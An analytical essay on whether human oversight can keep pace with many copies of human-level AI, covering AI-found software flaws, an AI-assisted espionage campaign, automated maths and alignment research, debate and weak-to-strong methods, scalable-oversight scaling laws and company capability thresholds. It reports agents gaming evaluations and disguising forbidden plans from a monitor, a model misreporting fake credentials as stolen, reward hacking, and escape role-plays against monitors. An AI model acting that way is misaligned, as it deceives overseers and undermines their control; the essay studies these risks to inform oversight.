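By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, a much higher share than Anthropic's one in eight. The comparison is loose because all six projects already had support from a GitHub security fund, and Microsoft may have kept only the flaws that were easiest to explain. Fourteen of the fixes had been released, and the other 41 were awaiting release. A maintainer of Netty, one of the six projects, said that finding flaws was no longer the bottleneck and that fixing them depended on maintainers' limited time.

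The pilot shifts the work of checking to the finder, who then has a reason to send fewer reports. Finders usually have the opposite incentive. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* notes that whoever sends a report may get the credit while the maintainer gets the work. Microsoft can afford seven researchers and depends on the software they were checking, but a stranger who runs an agent overnight in the hope of a CVE entry can't check its findings properly and may not want to. Projects could require a working demonstration of the flaw, but that would no longer keep many reports out, because AI has become good at writing demonstrations.

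### Patches that break things

Companies and agencies now have many more security fixes to install. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Microsoft fixed a then-record 622 flaws in its July update. In October it fixed more than 1,400, more than in any earlier full year, according to the news site Krebs on Security. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch the flaws Mythos found.

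Most of these mistakes had been in the code all along, so fixing them makes software safer in the long run, but a fix can also break a working system. Outages in November hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the National Security Agency and the Federal Aviation Administration. Hendrix and Faler cite reporting that suggests the rush to patch was partly to blame, though that doesn't establish the cause of each outage.

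Fear of breakage also delays many fixes. In a survey of 308 people who work on security, 28% gave it as the reason for putting off a fix, and 22% said they lacked time. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) adds that 83% were concerned about the volume of updates and 44% felt prepared for it. The head of a company that helped fund the survey wrote the article, but the answers fit what has happened since.

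Waiting to install a fix has become riskier. A published fix shows anyone who compares the old code with the new where the flaw was, and InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn such clues into a working attack. This shortens the time between a flaw's disclosure and its first use by attackers. Stenberg sees defenders use fixes too. As soon as curl announces one, researchers have their models search for similar mistakes.

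Suppose, as a made-up example, that attackers once needed 30 days to develop an attack from a published fix and now need one. A firm that takes 90 days to install fixes used to be exposed for 60 days and is now exposed for 89. A firm that takes 14 days used to be safe and is now exposed for 13. To be safe again, it would have to install every fix within a day, which leaves almost no time to test whether the fix breaks anything.

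Organizations that find vulnerabilities are shortening the deadlines they give maintainers. From January 2027, Anthropic plans to give maintainers 30 days to deal with a serious flaw before its technical details become public, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). This makes sense if attackers are likely to find the flaw within a month, but it will be hard on projects that already have a backlog.

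### The share that attackers use

Attackers haven't exploited most of these flaws. The French technology site Clubic reported in November that attackers were still exploiting about 1.4% of vulnerabilities. They had used two of the 442 CVE entries that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. Many of the new flaws require a combination of settings that no real user would choose, so they are of little use to criminals.

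This is good evidence against the more alarming forecasts, but if attackers exploit the same share of vulnerabilities while the total doubles, the number they exploit also doubles. If the 1.4% holds, attackers will have used about 1,400 of this year's first 100,000 vulnerabilities, compared with fewer than 700 of last year's. They may also exploit some of the recent ones later. A company can't safely ignore the other 98.6% unless it can tell in advance which flaws attackers will choose.

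Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, thinks the wave of AI-prompted patches may have peaked, according to a report that Hendrix and Faler list. Stenberg expected the load on curl to keep growing, though he said in his talk that the wave would probably slow eventually.

### An espionage campaign with few human decisions

Attackers can also use AI to carry out the break-in. In November 2025 Anthropic described a hacking campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and got into a few of them.

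Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six important decision points in each campaign. At its busiest, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic had first announced the rate as thousands of requests per second and corrected it the next day.

The attackers also had to check Claude's reports, because it sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery. But an attacker can put up with many more errors than a maintainer can, because a password that fails usually does the attacker no harm, while a bad fix to curl could reach billions of devices.

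Outside researchers were sceptical. Several complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that other defenders would need to look for the same attackers or check its account. Dan Tentler, a security researcher, doubted that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else, and Kevin Beaumont pointed out that the attackers weren't inventing anything new. Anthropic also sells AI for cyber defence, so it gains from a striking example of the threat. The 80 to 90% figure is hard to interpret in any case, because a person may choose whom to attack in a minute, and that choice may matter more than a thousand automated requests.

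After noticing the activity, Anthropic spent ten days working out its extent and banned accounts as it identified them. An attacker making several requests a second can do a great deal in that time.

### What exceeds parity

Much of curl's experience fits the parity argument well. Stenberg wrote in May that AI tools find familiar kinds of mistakes in new places, and that he hadn't seen one report a new kind of vulnerability. His team could understand and judge the reports, but there were too many of them. The tools are weaker than a good professional at deciding how serious a flaw is. In one analysis that KIberblick mentions, Claude rated 91.5% of findings as critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

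In other cases, AI tools do better than human reviewers. They can examine code for systems that curl's team cannot test, and compare it with more details of internet protocols and other people's libraries than one reviewer could keep in mind. When curl's human reviewers can find nothing more wrong with a complicated change, AI reviewers often still find a problem or two. iTnews' *Microsoft's MDASH AI vulnerability scanner finds four critical Windows RCEs* reports that the scanner found all 21 flaws planted in a program Microsoft uses to interview security researchers, with no false alarms, which presumably few candidates manage.

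Anthropic's ledger probably contains two kinds of flaw. A competent professional would have found some of them with enough time, and copies that were cheap to run supplied that time. Others may be flaws that such a person would have missed however long they looked. A single slow copy could have found those, so they are evidence of a gap in capability and don't show the effect of numbers or speed. The espionage campaign, by contrast, surpassed people only in speed. Anthropic says the attackers relied mostly on publicly available hacking tools that human intruders already used.

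## Automated research

Research results usually take longer to check than bug reports, which a software maintainer can often confirm by running the program. An agent can write a paper in a few days, and a specialist may then need days more to work out whether its conclusions follow from its experiments. By then, other researchers may have built on it. Mistakes matter most in research on AI itself, because companies use the results to train their next models, which then do more of the research.

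How much of this work falls on people depends mainly on whether a computer can check the result. In parts of mathematics it can.

### A proof by ten thousand agents

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids such as water and air. For about 90 years, mathematicians didn't know whether the speed of a smooth three-dimensional flow could grow without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the answer. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that this can happen.

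OpenAI divided its agents into groups whose members could message each other, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. It asked some groups to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity (internal friction) in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems, showed them that solution, and passed useful ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents found the Navier–Stokes proof 88 hours after the first agents started.

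The model behind these agents was well above human level in mathematics, so the run is useful here only as an example of scale. The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. If a day of human thought is equivalent to 240,000 tokens, one person would need more than 2,000 working years to think that much. Reading all the messages, at one minute each, would take a person over 20 working years.

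GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. An ordinary computer can therefore check the whole proof, so nobody had to read the AI's work to trust the result. Cook (2026) points out in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that writing such proofs was extremely tedious until very recently. AI has thus made mathematics easier to verify as well as to produce. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* gives an OpenAI researcher's estimate that the search cost several million dollars. Willison calculates that the tokens for all the problems OpenAI tried would have cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices.

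### What the proof check left open

A person still has to confirm that the Lean statement means the same as the original problem, but reading one statement closely takes much less effort than reading the proof.

Passing the check also doesn't make a proof readable. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, used several companies' AI models on closely related problems and announced their results 12 hours before OpenAI did. They had a Lean-checked proof by 22 August, but Buckmaster called the first AI proof he received "the most horrendous I have ever read" and apologised for one of their own papers, calling it "AI slop". Mathematicians can be certain that such a theorem is true and still need a lot of work to learn anything from it.

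The most bitter argument was about where OpenAI's ideas came from. The company had started its run after hearing rumours of the pair's progress. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, Buckmaster asked whether private material from the pair's use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, could have contributed to the result. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before publication, and that nobody had accessed their specific user data. It thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models.

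Some evidence supports OpenAI. Its proofs differ a good deal from the pair's, and its result for fluids without viscosity involves no external force, while theirs does. Both teams also relied heavily on published work by two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, so they could have reached similar ideas without a leak. This evidence doesn't settle the matter. Checking the proof in Lean can't settle it either, because the same proof would pass whether the agents had worked out every step or the model had picked up a key idea from someone's private files during training. The model's weights also keep no record of which text it learned each idea from.

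Checking that a proof is valid also doesn't reveal how the agents behaved while they looked for it. OpenAI relied on monitoring and isolation to keep 10,000 agents, which had access to internet text and coding tools, within their limits.

### Research that a benchmark can score

Few fields have a check as decisive as Lean, but a benchmark can score some kinds of AI research automatically. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten measurable faults in small open models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

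Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel on one fault at a time for up to 48 hours. Each agent chose a training method, wrote a short paper describing it, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and got a score from a separate evaluator. It could then read the other agents' results and try again. The evaluator disqualified methods that damaged the model's general abilities. On all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model's results on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

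For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety research proposed ideas for seven of the faults, taking up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, so five cost roughly $130 for that time, not counting the chips. Eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200.

The contest favored the agents, because the researchers couldn't test or revise their ideas, while the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. When scores are noisy, picking the highest of many exaggerates how good that method is. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of three points, the best would look about eight points better than it really is, even though every score was honestly measured. Running more agents increases this exaggeration. The remedy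 is to test the winner again on something new, such as the benchmark Chen and colleagues kept hidden.

The agents sometimes tried to exploit this kind of luck. Across the study they produced 1,601 methods, far more than people could check by rerunning them, so a Claude monitor read the code before each run and a second check looked for cheating afterward. The second check confirmed cheating in 39 cases (2.4%). In 26, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a better score. In eight, an agent had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the monitor. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three for its fault, and none became a reported result.

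This is somewhat reassuring, but the monitor that approved the code was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have shared the agents' blind spots. The 2.4% figure includes only the cheating that Claude recognised. The 1,601 methods also overlapped. Of those for sycophancy, 98% trained the small model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

### Research that experts have to judge

Benchmarks can't measure whether a question is worth asking or whether an experiment answers it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on two questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One concerned the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control those personas. The other was how to detect that a model for analysing tables has started receiving a different kind of data. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days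 and $3,000 of AI use for each question, plus chips for experiments. The people who wrote the papers then graded its work as conference reviewers would.

They rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had handled all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashing machines, though most of the study's collaborators had expected them to fail at the engineering. But the agents showed poor judgement. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, based on small tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Neither spent half its AI budget. When AI reviewers told them the papers were too weak, they added caveats instead of trying something else.

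The study can't show how often agents fail, because it covered only two questions and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Still, the agents fell far short of the standard, and a rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same weaknesses.

The AI reviewers noticed many of the same faults as the experts, but this does not show that they could replace the experts as overseers. Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. The AI reviews also listed the fatal flaws alongside minor ones. The experts could tell them apart, but they had spent months on the same questions, and grading at that depth takes days. A company could easily run a thousand such agents for a week, but it would not find a thousand such experts to grade their work.

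Judging proposals before anyone runs the experiments would save a lot of this effort. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge them. Experienced AI safety researchers scored AI-written research proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The test used only the 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers were strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would pick the same proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked it 60% of the time.

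Even a score of 60% may overstate a model's ability to judge research, because random guessing on 92 pairs would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. Models that do better on general tests of agents have not yet done better on this test. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on those general tests but scored near chance here.

The test has weaknesses. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* worked out that the human reviewers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the model had used little reasoning and no web search. The human reviewers were not very reliable either, with an estimated agreement of 53% before discussion. The 77% applies to cases that the study selected because reviewers felt sure and saw a large difference, so a laboratory that hired more reviewers could expect considerable disagreement on other cases.

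### Who supervises the work inside AI companies

According to *The State of AI*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its production software in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. That figure doesn't show who decided what to build. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of making a new model into research and engineering, which includes writing code and overseeing training. The NeurIPS experiment suggests that agents are much more ready to take over the engineering than the research.

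Anthropic's staff now monitor their agents, and this seems to be changing whom the company hires. Wilmers and colleagues found that junior positions now make up a smaller share of its technical hiring, and that managers increasingly look for autonomy and judgement over technical expertise. This suits a company that needs people to supervise agents, but it may be a poor way to train future supervisors if people learn to judge technical work by doing it as juniors.

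Outsiders mostly rely on what the companies choose to disclose. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI advertised in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model, Luna, and saved its researchers several weeks. OpenAI's 81-page document on the models' safety didn't mention this work. Anthropic has proposed that laboratories report how much of their research AI performs, and plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

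### The load on peer review

Scientists outside these companies depend on peer review, in which other researchers read a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. Agents can now write papers without human help. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a coding agent that chose its own questions and wrote five finished papers. AI reviewers rated them favourable or borderline for a workshop but below the standard of a main conference, and found little novelty. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports small candidate results in several unrelated fields. The agents found that some of these were already known, and someone will have to review the rest to find out how many hold up.

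Peer review was unreliable even before automated research. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. According to a summary by Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected by a different committee. By those figures, a different committee would also have accepted roughly one in six of the rejected papers. NeurIPS also asks reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments without verifying every line.

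An unreliable filter such as peer review works tolerably when each paper takes months to write, but badly when an author can submit many. If an agent's papers are poor and each has a 2% chance of acceptance, submitting fifty gives a 64% chance that at least one is accepted. The developer can then announce the acceptance without mentioning the other papers, and no single reviewer would be able to tell.

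The extra papers also make peer review less reliable. Submissions to AI conferences were already growing so fast that many papers went to reviewers who were inexperienced or worked in another specialty. Kirgis and colleagues expect AI-written submissions to make this worse. A good paper written by a person is then less likely to reach a reviewer who understands it.

### Errors that reach the next model

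A mistaken safety study inside an AI company could do much more harm than a rejected paper, which may only waste the reviewers' time. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a company that uses many copies of its current model to study whether the next one is safe. If the answer is yes, the next model helps to assess the one after it. They assume that the models aren't trying to deceive anyone, and argue that the company could still end up confident in a dangerous model.

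One argument starts from judgements that people are bad at and nobody can easily check, such as how much a model's honesty in a staged test reveals about its honesty in real use. If people train agents by rewarding research they approve of, the agents will learn to avoid only the errors that reviewers notice. Agents also make mistakes that a human colleague wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. As agents produce more research, the total number of errors grows, and reviewers in a hurry catch fewer of them.

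Even sound studies can add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model is unsafe. Ten papers then report results that would each be twice as likely if the model were safe. If the papers are independent, the chance that the model is unsafe falls to about 0.02%. If all ten rest on the same assumption and provide no more evidence than one paper, it falls only to 11%. Copies of one model tend to make the same assumptions, so ten papers from ten copies may be much closer to the second case.

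In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes. Here the decisive experiment would be to release the model and see whether it does harm. The mistakes can also accumulate over generations of models. If each safety assessment has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that ten in a row are all right is about 60%.

Bowkis and colleagues also worry that people may be unable to follow the arguments of a superhuman AI, but the rest of their argument holds even for agents no better than the people who check their work. However, they offer only an argument and don't report a case in which an undetected error passed from one model to its successor.

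The route by which such a fault could pass to a new model already exists. In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 choose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the new version scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The data from the best attempt contained only about 2,400 examples, which a person could read in a week at a minute each. That reader might well catch a harmful example, but would find it much harder to notice that the data did nothing about a fault nobody had thought to measure.

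### How much do experiments slow this down?

Sceptics reply that successors can't arrive very quickly, because AI research needs chips and time for experiments as well as ideas. Estimates differ widely on how much progress would speed up if people worked faster. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a roughly fortyfold productivity gain, about ten times the gain it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this estimate. Its own guess is that progress would double if people worked about five times faster.

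Amdahl's law suggests that the two sides disagree less than it seems. If a fortyfold gain only doubles the rate of progress, about 49% of the time must go on experiments and other steps that faster workers can't shorten. If a fivefold gain is enough to double it, the figure is about 38%. Even infinitely fast workers would make progress only 2.1 times as fast on the first assumption and 2.7 times as fast on the second. This calculation treats the amount of experimenting as fixed, but better researchers might need fewer experiments.

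A slower pace would give overseers more time with each new model, but it wouldn't make undetected errors easier to find. Waiting for experiments slows safety research too. Chen and colleagues' agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour on one chip. Some faults may appear only after a model has worked as an agent for days, and fixes for those take days to test. Chen and colleagues worry that safety could therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback comes sooner.

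## Controls that assume one side is more capable

Many of the methods researchers are developing to check AI's work address the worry that people won't understand it. To see how much such a method would help with human-level AI, we can assume that the AI and its overseer are equally good at the task. We can then ask whether the problem the method was built for still exists, and whether the method is still useful.

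For example, a translation tool helps a supervisor check invoices in a language they can't read, but it doesn't help one who reads the language fluently and has a million invoices to check.

### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI that knows more than people do. Two equally capable AIs argue for opposite answers to a question, and a human judge who couldn't have answered it alone decides who is right. They hoped that a false answer would be harder to defend, because the opponent would attack its weakest point.

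Debate can help people who know little about a subject. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about obscure scientific and technical developments. Human judges chose the right answer 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterward. When a single AI argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, accuracy barely changed. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance.

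*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) comes closest to a zero-gap experiment. One AI proposed a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle, a critic running the same model agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker AI judged whether the solution was correct. The table compares the judge's score in this setup with its score when the proposer defended the solution without a critic. Scores are out of 100 and give equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

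| Task | Debating model (share it solves alone) | Judge (share it solves alone) | Critic better than the judge at checking? | Change in the judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Yes | +7 to +14, depending on the prompt |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | No | +1, not significant |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | No | 0 |
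| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | Yes | +14 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | Yes | +16 |

The debating model was better than the judge at solving the problems in all five pairs. But debate didn't help in the two pairs where the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the result is what one would expect if debate works by giving the judge an ability it lacks.

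At parity, debate loses its original purpose, but it might still save reviewers' time. A reviewer who would need an hour to find a faulty line of code may be able to confirm the fault in a minute once a critic points to it. In the experiment, the critic's opening message provided nearly all the benefit, so a company could skip the later rounds. Some mathematical versions of debate are designed to save human effort. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), they need only a few human judgments to catch a wrong claim.

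However, Elasky and colleagues measured accuracy, not time. They also found that in the two pairs where debate didn't help, the judges did less checking of their own when given a critique. The gpt-oss judge had worked through the problem itself in 67 to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31% with one. A tired human reviewer might well check less too when given a critique.

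Developers can also use debate in training, where an AI judge scores far more answers than people could. A model that tries enough answers will find some that the judge wrongly accepts, and training then rewards it for producing more of them, a problem called reward hacking. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes training a Google model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge worked without a critic, the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined as it learned to fool the judge. Debate, which added a critic, brought accuracy to 74.7%, and it largely stayed there. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap between that result and the peak without a critic.

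The critic could also fool the judge. In early trials without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing at length. Using debate this way may still help when the judge is as capable as the model, because the judge will also have blind spots and training makes enough attempts to find them. This is untested, since the model in this experiment soon became more capable than its judge.

### Recursive reward modelling and weak labels

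A reward model predicts how highly people would rate an AI's output, and developers use its scores to train the AI. This fails when people can't judge the output. In 2018, Jan Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling to address this problem. Developers would first train AI assistants on easier tasks, then have them help people judge harder work, and use those judgements to train a more capable AI. That AI could then help people judge still harder work.

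People who can already judge the work don't need this chain of assistants, but a single assistant could still save them time by pointing out what deserves a closer look. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier studies in which AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the AI sometimes invented problems. Ruling these out takes time, as curl's maintainers learned, so an assistant that invents too many problems is worse than no assistant.

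Weak-to-strong training, which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a weak AI to stand in for human teachers. The weak model labels a set of examples, with some errors, and a stronger model trains on those labels. The stronger model often becomes more accurate than the weak one. *DC-W2S* (2026) attributes this to the stronger model's better internal representations. Roughly, the stronger model already represents the subject well, and training on the labels mainly teaches it which task to perform.

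Researchers measure success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy).

If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 70%, and the student would have scored 80% after training on correct labels, then the student has recovered half the gap. Results vary widely. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), with the old model GPT-2 as the teacher, an established version of the method recovered 61% of the gap on one set of questions, 27% on another and −11% on a third, where the student did worse than its teacher. A more selective version raised those figures to 65%, 35% and 15%. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found that the basic method often leaves the student worse than its teachers on data unlike its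 training examples.

When the gap is zero, there is no lost accuracy to recover, and the measure is undefined because its denominator is zero. Labels from a cheap model may still be useful, since no company can pay experts to label millions of examples. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a way to estimate, before training, which of a weak teacher's labels to trust. A company with few experts could use these estimates to choose which labels the experts check.

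### Overseers who need to be better

Other controls depend on the overseer being more capable. The most common is expert review, in which a senior person checks a less experienced person's work. It is still useful where experts are more capable than the AI. For example, experienced safety researchers judge research proposals more reliably than current models do.

Reviewers can also catch mistakes made by someone as capable as they are, but it usually takes them longer. A senior lawyer may see at a glance what is wrong with a junior's contract, while another junior has to work through it clause by clause. The senior might need half an hour per contract and the other junior two hours. At that ratio, a firm whose AI catches up with its reviewers may need four times as many reviewer hours to check the same number of contracts. Parity makes the volume problem worse in this case, because the reviewers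 lose the advantage that let them check quickly.

A company can also have its most capable model monitor cheaper, less capable ones. Unlike senior lawyers, the monitor can run in as many copies as the company can pay for, so it can keep up with both the volume and the difficulty of their work. But this can't work for the most capable model itself. Another copy of that model could monitor it, but would tend to miss the same things. Researchers are also studying how a weaker model that people trust can help supervise a stronger one they don't.

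### How oversight fails as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how quickly an overseer's chances fall as the AI it oversees becomes more capable. They had language models play four games:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify the one player who is secretly working against them.
- In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right.
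- In Backdoor Code, one model hides a fault in a program and another looks for it.
- In Wargames, one model role-plays an escape from an AI company and another plays its monitor.

They measured ability in Elo points, a rating system from chess in which only the difference between two players matters. If the adversary's rating in a game is *D* points higher than the overseer's, the overseer wins with probability

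1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400)).

Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance of winning, and an overseer 400 points behind wins about one game in eleven. Each model also had a general rating, based on a website where people compare chatbots' answers. Two models with the same general rating may have very different ratings in a particular game, because one role can be harder than the other.

When the overseer and the AI have equal general ability, the overseer's chances depend on the game. In Backdoor Code the overseer had the advantage, and even the strongest adversaries won only about half their games against the weakest overseers. In Wargames the AI often escaped. When the adversary was 400 points ahead in general ability, the estimated success of oversight ranged from just under 10% in Wargames to just over 51% in Debate. These estimates allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks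 a slightly stronger one, which checks a stronger one still. According to the researchers' online summary, also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, success falls to nearly zero at a gap of about 1,000 points.

The direction of the result is more believable than the exact percentages. The 400-point figures are extrapolations: the general ratings listed in the summary run from 1103 to 1377, so no overseer on that list faced a gap of more than 274 points. The researchers also told the models to be deceptive instead of training them to be, and an AI that can describe an escape in a role-play may be unable to carry one out.

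Engels and colleagues consider only cases where the AI is more capable than its overseer, reasoning that otherwise people would already have a trusted overseer stronger than the AI. That is reasonable for a single contest, but many copies can produce many contests. They also point out that if contests recur and any failure is permanent, the chance of staying in control falls exponentially. An overseer who wins 99% of independent contests has about an even chance of losing at least one in 69. A thousand fast copies could make 69 attempts in minutes, while a single slow copy might take months. Copies' attempts would probably resemble each other, so the risk would grow more slowly than this, but even an overseer at least as capable as the AI could still lose.

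### What companies' capability thresholds measure

AI companies use capability thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. They test what the model can do, and if it is dangerous enough they may restrict who can use it or protect its weights more carefully. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy in 2023 committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Laws in California, New York and the European Union have since built on such frameworks.

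Most thresholds concern what one model can do, or how much it can help one person or team. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 has one threshold for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make chemical or biological weapons, and another for models that could replace a world-leading specialist on such a project. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release when a model reaches a "High" threshold, and also during development when it reaches a "Critical" one. In 2026 OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities in a new model. It had rated earlier models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

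This approach suits weapons that could kill huge numbers of people in a single attack, where one capable helper may be enough. It suits fraud much less well, because a model that writes phishing emails only as well as an ordinary criminal has no remarkable ability for a test to find. Running a million copies instead of a thousand doesn't change what each copy can do. OpenAI's framework does take some account of scale, mentioning "scaled cyberattacks" as a risk in a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*.

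Two of Anthropic's thresholds come closer to measuring the whole population of copies. The policy uses the heading "Capability or usage threshold", and one entry covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a "moderate capacity" for autonomous action and subterfuge. A company could therefore cross this threshold by giving its model more work and more access, without improving the model.

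The other threshold concerns automated research. A company's models reach it if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The cost limit makes the threshold depend partly on how many copies can run, because a model that could replace any researcher but cost a hundred times as much could never run in many copies. Anthropic would also consider the threshold reached if AI progress became twice as fast, probably because of automated research. That would mean two years' progress in one, so if the effective computing power behind AI normally grew 9-fold in a year, it would grow 81-fold instead. This measure doesn't depend on whether a few brilliant copies or a million ordinary ones did the research.

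Such thresholds are hard to apply. In February 2026, under an earlier version of the policy, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed its threshold for AI research, but said the assessment was more subjective than it would like. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticises OpenAI's framework for using the term "superhuman research-scientist" without defining it. It also notes that outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cybersecurity risks but not for self-improvement. A model that only matched good human researchers wouldn't be "superhuman", however many copies ran, although the company might notice the copies from how quickly its models improved.

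None of the thresholds described here limits the number of copies, the speed of each copy or total use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit Californian and European rules, adds risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control. These tiers at least cover the kinds of harm that many copies could do.

A limit on the number of copies would be a crude safeguard, because ten thousand copies that summarise emails are probably less dangerous than ten that can move a bank's money. Anthropic's combination of reliance and access seems a better guide to how much damage a population of copies could do, though it would be more useful if it specified how much reliance is too much.

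### Is a crowd of equals more capable than its overseer?

One objection to the zero-gap test is that people have to control the whole system, and the copies together are far more capable than their overseer even though each copy alone is not. Ten thousand fast copies, for example, can check a million invoices in a day, which no accountant can do. Nick Bostrom counted both great speed and great numbers as forms of superintelligence. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines agentic AI partly by the fact that people oversee it much less often than it acts.

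This objection is correct about the system as a whole. The size of a capability gap depends on the task, and an AI system that has no advantage at paying one invoice may have an enormous advantage at paying a million in a day. But a gap in numbers or speed needs a different remedy from a gap in understanding. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether more reviewers with the same skills, each with enough time, could check the work. Ten thousand supervisors could check ten thousand AI clerks as thoroughly as one supervisor checks one clerk, but adding reviewers doesn't help with a proof about fluid flow if none of them can follow it.

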